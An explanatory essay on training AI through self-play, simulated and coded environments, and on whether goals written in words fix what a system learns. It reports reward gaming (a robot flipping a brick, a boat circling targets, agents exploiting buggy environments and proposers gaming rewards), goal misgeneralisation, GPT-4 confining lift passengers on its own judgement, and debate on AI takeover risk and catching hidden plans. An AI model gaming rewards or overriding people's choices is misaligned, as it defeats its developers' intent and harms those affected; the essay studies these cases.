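Poker has less in common with algebra than programming does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The only reward came from each game's final result. The researchers then tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, six in mathematics.

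| Model | Earlier training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Pretraining | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretraining | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B | Base model | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Also trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Training by playing only poker raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the score only to 39.7, so the model gained more from playing than from copying good players. Models that trained against a fixed opponent improved at first but levelled off once they had found its weaknesses.

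Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning from the games and applied them to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the written reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures fit their explanation, but they depend on another model's labels and don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

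The gains were small for the two models that had already had further training, which suggests that for a base model, the games partly substitute for ordinary further training. Win rates in the games also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won an average of 59.5% of the time across those games and three new ones, compared with 18.7% for the base model. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% of the time without this practice. In one of the new games, a dice game, the base model won 0.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%, a gap so large that the base model was probably failing to play properly at all.

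In both experiments, practice in one subject improved performance in another without human-written exercises, but neither experiment shows that practice made a model far more capable than developers could have made it by ordinary methods.

### Why long runs stall

More practice in a closed system does not always make a model more able. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds. In R-Zero, a questioner writes mathematics problems and a solver attempts each one several times. Nothing outside the system checks the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. A solver that usually makes the same mistake on a problem will therefore train itself to make that mistake more often. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9.

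Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of anything new to learn. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then see how well it predicts the next round's:

C = (average loss on the new round) − (average loss on the old round)

If the small model's average loss is 1.2 on the old material and 1.5 on the new, C is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. In the R-Zero run, C fell to zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. A fall to zero is therefore a useful warning that a run is exhausted. But random text is also hard to predict, so a high C doesn't prove that the new material is worth learning.

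Several groups have found that the exercises models generate can be repetitive, and so fail to cover the full range of tasks. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools, and reports that a model asked only for diverse tasks keeps producing a few familiar kinds. It therefore gives the model a subject and a number of tools for each task, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which "surface variation masks semantic repetition" (*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, 2026). For example, a problem about trains and one about water tanks may need the same calculation. *R-Diverse* detects this repetition by using code to compare the skills that problems require, but acknowledges that the method may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise.

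A small amount of outside material can greatly increase the variety of the questions a model writes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measures variety with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. When models wrote 1,000 questions with no examples, DeepSeek-V4's set scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1. A set of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0, and questions generated by drawing on that whole set scored 29.1. The new questions were more varied than the examples, so the model did more than copy them.

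The proposer can also learn to exploit its reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that long runs level off because the proposer earns its reward with artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. They gave the same model a third role as a guide, which scores each new problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to a list of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds of this training on formal proofs in Lean, a model with seven billion parameters solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters given four attempts at each, so stalling is not inevitable. The guide resembles Schaul's meta-critic, but it had a list of targets and a proof checker to catch mistakes.

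*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study which found that self-play normally collapses if nothing controls what enters the training data or ties the reward to reality. The survey also reports that when language models hold long conversations with themselves, they drift into the same few patterns whatever the topic, so current models would apparently be poor at sustaining a philosophical discussion among themselves.

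Yu and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most studies of self-play concern subjects with checkable answers, with much less work on tasks such as creative writing or forming scientific hypotheses. So there is good evidence that practice in code and formal mathematics can keep improving a model when the feedback is sound, but little evidence either way about practice in judgement, which Schaul's many games are supposed to provide.

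### Games without instructions

Mathematics benchmarks are a limited test of general ability because they resemble a great deal of existing text. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a later rescoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested.

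A second score for Astra, 99.9%, caused a dispute about the harness, the program that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9% score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. It reduced the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000.

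OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history was condensed.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, so how the harness handled memory mattered more than extra reasoning.

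The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, because they all run under the same conditions. But OpenAI has a point that it understates what Astra can do. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move, except for a few notes, would also play worse than usual. Even the lower score is a very large improvement in six months.

These results make the strongest form of Ngo's worry less plausible, because Astra, unlike a chess program, can play unfamiliar games. Its method is also relevant to the language-sufficiency claim. ARC Prize observed it turning the games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Astra used something like a language to understand games that nobody had described to it, which fits Rothschild's view that language is such good training material because it has ready-made abstractions.

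The score doesn't show which part of Astra's training produced this ability, and practice on other interactive games might have contributed a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore only indirect evidence about whether practice on tasks set in language produces general ability.

### Helping to build the next AI

Hubinger asked for less, only that the first advanced system be good at helping to build the second. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models now do a substantial amount of this work.

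In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

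The laboratories measured all of this themselves and have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. A share of code is also hard to interpret, because a thousand lines of routine testing code may matter less than one line that changes how a model learns.

In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Astra came out after the study.

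The independent study and the companies' reports are compatible. Both suggest that models are now good at carrying out research that someone else has specified. Models seem to be worse at deciding which questions are worth asking and whether a result answers them. The self-play experiments suggest one possible reason. A model can practise engineering against tests that show whether the code works, but no one has a comparable test for whether a research idea is good.

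AI systems have probably met Hubinger's target if "helping" means writing code and running experiments. But people still choose what the systems work on, and his bet on language alone remains untested because the systems learned from much more than text.

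## Environments written or simulated by language models

Most of the practice described so far took place in environments that people had already built, such as a Python interpreter, a proof checker or a game of poker. A general system would need practice in thousands of other settings, most of which nobody has programmed. If a developer could write a paragraph about a setting and get a working environment back, language could supply much more of the training environment than just the task.

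*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) divides methods for creating environments with language models into neural and symbolic synthesis. In neural synthesis, a model simulates the environment by generating what the agent sees after each action. In symbolic synthesis, rules or code determine what happens. A language model can write that code in advance, and the environment then runs without the model.

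Suppose a language model simulates an environment described as "an online bookshop where customers can cancel an order before it ships". When an agent cancels an order, the model might reply that the refund will arrive in three to five days. The description doesn't mention refunds, so the model has added this detail from its training on text about shops. If the agent asks about the order ten steps later, the model has to infer from the transcript that the order no longer exists. A coded bookshop stores the cancellation in a database, where it persists, but the shop has refunds only if the programmer included them.

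### GPT-4 as a game world

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 as a simulator on 31 text games about science and common sense. Each state was a structured list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 received a correct state, an action and, in most conditions, the rules of the game, and had to produce the next state. For example, if the agent turns on the tap above a cup, the next state should show the tap on and the cup filled with water.

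GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the changes that an action caused directly, such as a tap turning on, and at most 49.7% of the changes that followed without further action, such as a cup filling. When it had to predict both kinds together, its best score was 59.9% on steps where something changed. Most of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as working out a temperature. Four of the researchers also made mistakes, averaging 80% on a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half the answers right.

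### How errors accumulate

GPT-4 started each of those predictions from a correct state. A simulator used for training has to continue from states it wrote itself. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that an episode of n steps contains no error is

pⁿ

Wang and colleagues point out that at 59.9% accuracy per step, fewer than 1% of ten-step episodes are free of error. Longer episodes are a problem even for much more accurate simulators. At 95% accuracy per step, about 8% of 50-step episodes are free of error, and at 99%, about 60% are. A simulator needs about 99.8% accuracy per step to complete 90% of 50-step episodes without error.

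A single error can change what the agent learns. If the simulated bookshop loses the record that an order has shipped and lets the agent cancel it, the agent may earn its reward and learn that it needn't check whether an order has shipped. The error also changes the shop's rules for the rest of the episode.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, so the formula can be too pessimistic. For example, average accuracy would be 95% if a quarter of the episodes had errors in a fifth of their steps and the rest had none, and 75% of episodes would then be free of error. But clustered errors can also do more damage than scattered ones, because an agent that repeatedly encounters the same mistake has many chances to learn the wrong behavior from it.

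Some simulation errors hardly matter to an agent, such as when a simulated computer gives a program a different identification number from the one a real computer would have chosen. Other errors are just as small but can change what an agent should do, such as "shipped" for "not shipped". Many tests of text simulators measure how closely the simulator's wording matches the real next state, but *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a close match doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in both.

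### Learning in a simulated world

Developers have good reasons to tolerate some errors in these environments. Real websites are slow to practise on and hard to reset, and an agent that deletes something may not be able to get it back. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent needs varied, informative experience in which consequences follow from actions, rather than a perfectly realistic world.

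The DreamGym system uses an eight-billion-parameter language model as the environment. At each step, the model receives the task, the episode so far and a few similar experiences retrieved from a store. It reasons in writing about what the agent's action would cause, then produces the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The states are much simpler than real web pages; for example, a shopping page is represented by a plain list of its items instead of its code. The model also writes new tasks based on those where the agent's success rate is closest to half.

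The table shows the percentage success rates of agents based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with one of the study's two algorithms. WebShop is a simulated shop, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and WebArena uses realistic copies of websites.

| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| ALFWorld | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
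| WebArena | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

On the first two benchmarks, training this agent in simulation worked nearly as well as training it in the real environment, and adding a little real training afterwards worked better than either alone. The advantage of simulated training on WebArena is less impressive, because the real version is badly suited to reinforcement learning and all the scores are low.

The agent trained only in simulation, but Chen and colleagues had trained the simulator on recordings of agents using the real environments, with written explanations of why each action led to the next state. Information about the real sites therefore reached the agent through the simulator. The explanations also helped, since removing the simulator's reasoning in an experiment on WebShop reduced the agent's success rate from 63.9% to 55.8%. Practice on one of the web benchmarks helped with the other,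 but performance dropped sharply when agents trained on websites moved to ALFWorld.

Newer simulators cover more kinds of environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds, including a command-line terminal, a search engine and an Android phone. A written prompt defines each environment. It specifies what to simulate and what the agent can do, and may include a starting state, examples and special instructions. One prompt describes a Linux computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a large software package should download normally and then fail to install because the disk is full.

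The Qwen Team tested its simulators on 2,170 steps taken from real environments. A separate language model compared each prediction with what happened and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best simulator averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Factual accuracy was the weakest area, and no model scored above 37.82 at simulating search, which depends on the changing contents of the web. These scores are averages of ratings, so they can't serve as p in the formula above, but they do show that the best simulators tested were far from reproducing real environments.

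Even so, agents sometimes learned more from simulated practice than from real practice. A search agent trained in simulation reached 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The simulator could be told to make the practice harder, for example by returning only part of an answer so that the agent had to search again. In another experiment, a better simulator produced a better agent. Practice on about 4,000 simulated office and computing tasks raised an agent's score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0 when the simulator was one of the specially trained models. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the score was 47.8, no better than before the practice.

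### From a website's name to a working program

A coded environment avoids the problem of a simulator losing earlier information. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline called Agent World Model, in which GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments as programs with databases.

The pipeline starts from the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 uses them as examples to invent more scenarios, such as shops, travel services and project trackers. A filter keeps services where users create, change or delete records and rejects those where they mostly read, such as news sites. Another filter removes scenarios that are too similar. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario, with all the names and numbers the agent will need. Every task assumes that the user has already logged in.

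The tasks determine what the database must contain. If one task is to cancel an order, the database needs a table of orders with a status column. GPT-5 designs the tables and fills them with sample records, making sure that each task is possible. For a task about updating a product's stock, for example, the shop needs a product in stock.

Next, GPT-5 lists the operations the agent can use and writes Python code for each one. The agent can edit the database only through these operations. The database holds the environment's state, and the code is its transition rule. On average, an environment has 35 operations, between 18 and 19 tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

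Finally, GPT-5 writes a checking program for each task, which compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. GPT-5 also acts as a judge. It reads the checking program's findings together with a record of what the agent did, and the reward follows from its verdict:

- 1 if the agent completed the task
- 0.1 if it completed part of the task
- 0 if the agent or the environment failed

An incorrectly formatted request immediately ends the attempt with a reward of −1. The environment uses a language model only for scoring. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained with this combined scoring did better than agents rewarded by the checking programs alone.

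When a program fails to run, the pipeline sends the error message back to GPT-5, which gets up to five attempts to fix the program. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments. Many bugs remain, because a program can run and still do the wrong thing. GPT-5.1 examined 100 of the environments, found bugs in 74, and estimated that the bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83 and estimated that they made 11.5% of the tasks impossible.

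These bugs differ from a simulator's mistakes. If the code for cancelling orders is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time, and an episode that never uses it is unaffected. The chance of an error therefore depends on which operations the agent uses and doesn't follow the pⁿ formula. A programmer can also find and correct the faulty line, but until then every agent that cancels an order learns from the same error.

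### Code against simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the environments by training Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of them. They then evaluated the models on three benchmarks that the environments weren't designed for. BFCLv3 tests whether a model uses software functions correctly. In τ²-bench, the model deals with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as maps and financial data.

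They also trained agents on the same tasks and operations with GPT-5 simulating the responses. Of these studies, this comes closest to comparing code and simulation directly. EnvScaler, another method, had produced 191 coded environments from existing sets of tasks, but its developers hadn't released a model of the largest size. The table gives overall scores as percentages and model sizes in billions of parameters.

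| Benchmark | Size | Before training | Simulated by GPT-5 | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 | 54.92 | 55.52 | 54.06 | 64.50 |
| | 8 | 53.83 | 52.53 | 36.83 | 65.94 |
| | 14 | 61.25 | 67.68 | – | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench, one attempt | 4 | 15.83 | 13.67 | 28.96 | 22.57 |
| | 8 | 26.44 | 31.30 | 39.39 | 33.45 |
| | 14 | 36.69 | 31.39 | – | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 4.47 | 6.70 |
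| | 8 | 6.70 | 6.15 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| | 14 | 8.38 | 10.62 | – | 12.29 |

Agents trained in the coded environments did better than those trained in the simulated ones in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are very small. MCP-Universe appears to have 179 tasks, based on the reported percentages, so the smallest model's improvement from 6.15% to 6.70% means it completed one more task. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because the tasks it started from overlap with that benchmark.

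The comparison favours code but is not conclusive, because GPT-5 had no special training as a simulator. The Qwen Team's results suggest that such training can determine whether a simulator provides useful practice, so a specially trained one might have closed some of the gap. It would still have needed to run at every step, which makes training slower and more expensive.

Variety also mattered. Training the smallest model on only ten of the coded environments made it much worse, while training on 100 improved it and 526 improved it further. On BFCLv3, the middle-sized model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest. It seems to have become more reliable at using tools but little better at planning long tasks.

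### Fictional worlds made by rules

GPT-5 needed knowledge of shops and project trackers to write them. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) generates its environments without a language model. Its program invents people, connects them at random as relatives and friends, and fills in templates to produce an article about each person. Grammatical rules generate questions with up to seven links, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" Each question has a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which computes the correct answers from the facts of the fictional world.

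The agent receives only the question and a search engine for the articles. It has to find Alice's parents before it can look for their friends. Its reward is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that it found. If there are two correct answers and the agent gives only one of them, P is 1, R is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.67.

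Kabra and colleagues trained four small language models on about 55,000 of these questions, then tested them on six sets of questions about articles from or based on Wikipedia. Every model improved on every set. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four, rose from 25.5 to 48.4 on a similar F1 measure that compares the words of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 3.8 to 27.0 on one set. Such a low starting score suggests that the model could barely use the search tool at first, so some of its improvement probably came from learning to use it. The models also did about as well in a new fictional world as in the one they had trained in, so they had not just memorised the inhabitants of the first world.

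On the three test sets that used the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training on the same number of fictional ones. On three newer and harder sets, the Qwen models did better after training on fictional questions.

Two of those newer sets help to explain this. Their questions have the same structure, but one set uses real names and the other invented ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher with the real names, presumably because it remembered some of the facts. Training on real questions increased the gap to 11 points, while fictional training reduced it almost to zero. In a fictional world, a model can't answer from memory and has to search. But the effect varied between models. Phi-4-mini's gap was 7.0 points before fictional training and 8.4 after it.

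Although the environment's rules were exact, agents learned an unintended lesson in another version of it. In that version, the researchers added details to the questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" An unusual hobby was often enough to find the right article in one search, so agents learned to put the whole question into the search engine. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

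### What does the defining

When a language model simulates an environment, both the written description and the model's prior knowledge define it. In the tests of GPT-4, removing all written rules lowered its best score for predicting a complete change only from 59.9% to 54.1%, so it could often guess how ordinary objects behave. But its accuracy at predicting whether the player had scored or finished the game fell from 92.1% to 61.5%. A model can't infer from general knowledge how many points a particular game gives for filling a cup. The description therefore contributes most where the environment differs from what the model would expect.

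*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports smaller gains from simulated training when the simulator lacks a detailed description of the starting state. A longer description leaves less for the model to fill in, but the model still determines whatever the description omits. The text alone therefore may not define a single environment. For example, two simulators given the same description of a bookshop may apply different refund policies, and one simulator may invent a new policy each time it runs.

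In Agent World Model, almost all the content comes from GPT-5's prior knowledge, since the only human contribution to a scenario may be a famous name. One environment, for example, is called "Spotify". GPT-5 writes the program from an English description, but after that only the code determines what happens. If the description allows cancellations only before shipping but the code also allows them afterwards, the agent trains in a shop where shipped orders can be cancelled.

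In PhantomEnvironments, hand-written rules define the whole environment. The agent reads and writes English, but the rules generate the English articles and questions. This supports the wide version of the language claim more than the narrow one, because no English description produced the world.

All of these methods work best when the world they copy is itself made of software or text. A database can hold nearly everything that matters about an order, but not everything that matters about a laser. If a model had been trained only on the laser literature of the early 1970s, it would probably have written a simulated laboratory in which the length of the top lead made no difference. An agent could have practised there until it scored perfectly and still built a real laser that didn't fire.

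## Whether a goal stated in words fixes what is rewarded

If a simulated shop's code doesn't match its description, an agent can earn its reward by doing what the description forbids. The third premise of the argument from language to safety is that what designers write determines what the training rewards and what the system learns, which would rule out such cases.

A goal stated in words may not produce the intended behaviour for three reasons: people may not write what they mean, the score may not measure what they wrote, and the system may not learn what the score was meant to teach. For example, a history teacher who wants pupils to understand the First World War might write "know the causes of the war" on the syllabus, which leaves out most of what she wants. She then sets a multiple-choice test, which measures whether pupils recognise the causes. One pupil gets full marks because he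 has noticed that the longest option is usually right.

### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have studied the difference between what people mean and what they write for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture*, Waismann thought language necessarily has open texture.

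Open texture is harder to remove than the open details in the kitchen example. A designer can settle whether the kettle works by adding a sentence, but nobody can list everything that might one day turn up in a park. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and quotes the two handicaps Hart thought every rule-maker faces, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who wrote the park rule didn't foresee delivery robots, and when one arrives, they may realize they never decided how much quiet they would give up for convenience.

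The lawyer Lon Fuller didn't accept that the meaning of a word settles even the core cases of a rule. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) describes a working Second World War truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it isn't obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a late train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. A reward function that detected sleep would penalize the passenger and not the other man, which is surely the reverse of what the law was for.

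*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes the dispute as one about the relative importance of language and purpose. Anyone who turns a sentence into a score has to choose which of the two to score by. Scoring by the words is easier to automate but gets the station case wrong. Scoring by the purpose requires a judge who knows the purpose, and there may be several. The truck does no harm if the rule is meant to protect quiet and safety, but citizens who think it an eyesore might say the rule is also meant to keep the park pleasant to look at.

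### Going on in the same way

Hart drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains. Wittgenstein's own problem about rules goes further, because it affects even rules with no vague words. In his example, a teacher shows a pupil how to count up in twos. The pupil counts correctly to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher tells him to go on in the same way, he says he has. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may understand the explanation in his own way too.

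A formula makes the point exact. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2n, and it also fits

2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of k, because the second part is zero for the first four terms. If k is 1, the fifth number is 34. More examples rule out this particular formula, but there are always infinitely many others that fit.

People can teach each other to count because they tend to find the same ways of continuing a series natural. A machine may not share those tendencies. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, sees the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the reward behind someone's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A woman who walks home through the park every day may like trees, dislike traffic or be taking the shortest route. LaCroix points out that asking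 her what she prefers is quicker than inferring it from her behaviour.

### A necessary condition

LaCroix's main claim is that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. He treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), whose aims or knowledge may differ. He relies on a result from economics that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even when their aims conflict.

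Shared aims aren't enough for success. Suppose the principal picks a number and the agent has to guess it, and both get paid only if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but the agent will usually fail unless the principal can tell it the number. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of missing information. He thinks complex cases of alignment require language because it can convey information as precisely as anyone needs.

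LaCroix also argues from the history of AI. Early AI programs were brittle because programmers had to write every rule of behaviour by hand. Modern systems learn their behaviour, but developers still fix the objective in advance, and he expects that objective to be brittle in the same way. People's values change, so they need a way to keep telling the system what they want.

The economic result is less helpful for AI than it appears, because the contract works by letting the principal see what the agent knows and does, and pay accordingly. An AI system's private information may include its own aims, and asking the system about them helps only if it answers honestly. Even if language is the best channel we know, another might also work. LaCroix offers a weaker claim than necessity, that language is highly valuable for alignment.

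LaCroix says that language is not sufficient. His argument is a good reason to state goals in words, but it doesn't support the premise that doing so determines what a system learns. He also doubts that today's language models really communicate, though he allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to solve some of these problems.

### Models that know what people mean

Language models have turned out to be good at working out what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the difficulty of stating a goal with a story about a man who asks a genie to get his mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 wouldn't make this mistake, because it generally does what people intend and gives reasonable answers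 to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

Barnett reports that people at MIRI replied that their argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values, which is different from understanding them. He accepts that caring is a separate problem and that GPT-4 doesn't solve it. But he argues that MIRI had also expected specifying the values to be hard, and that this now looks easier. That seems right for ordinary instructions. A current model would very probably understand why the station law was aimed at the man with the blanket.

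Models are less help with Hart's second handicap, because when a rule's writers never settled what they wanted, there is no intention for a model to discover. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a person or to allow harm by doing nothing. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It released them some time later, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good. The law doesn't specify which harm is worse, so GPT-4 had to decide that itself, even though it hadn't misread the law.

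### Goals kept in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base an argument about safety on this skill at interpretation in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do next. In one experiment, such agents were placed in a simulated town. One agent, Sam Moore, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking people to vote for him.

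They compare this with systems that learn their goals from reward. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to turn the brick upside down. A program playing a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled the same targets without ever finishing the race. Developers can tell a language agent to "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "try to win the race", and it will know that flipping bricks or going in circles is not what they asked for.

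Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the same argument about systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. In a new setting with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Another learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. The training left open whether colour or shape mattered, just as the pupil's first thousand answers left open what came next. A developer can tell a language agent which one matters.

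They also think that people could catch a dangerous agent by reading its plans. They start from an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities to get the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AGI, if someone builds it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this counts as a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents might cut the first and third factors to a tenth and halve the second, which gives about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the first and third are only halved and the second is cut by a quarter, they get 0.019. The results differ by a factor of almost 40 solely because the assumed reductions differ.

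One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers train the underlying model on human feedback and on long tasks, which changes its parameters and could give it badly generalised goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent is a different kind of system from the one they defended. In their design, the model isn't told that an agent will act on its answers. It also retains nothing between requests, so it could pursue a secret plan only by writing it in a memory that people can read. The commenter doubted that developers would keep to that design, because trained agents would probably work better. Many of the methods described in earlier sections, including DreamGym and Agent World Model, train language models directly to act as agents, which supports the commenter's doubt.

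Open texture is also a problem for goals stated in words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, that finds an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might carry on mining, but reply that a person might too, and that the agent's written reasoning would at least show why it did. This is a fair defence of language agents in comparison with human miners, but it implies that the sentence "extract the minerals" didn't settle what to do.

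### Scoring one answer

Training requires a numerical score, even when the goal is stated in words. When no program can check a model's answers, developers often have another language model, called a judge model, score them against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, notes this shift away from human raters. It also finds that most of those papers don't define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in.

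Suppose the task is "explain to a patient how to take this medicine safely". A developer writes a rubric with four criteria, and a judge scores two answers.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns about alcohol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says when to call a doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 10 |

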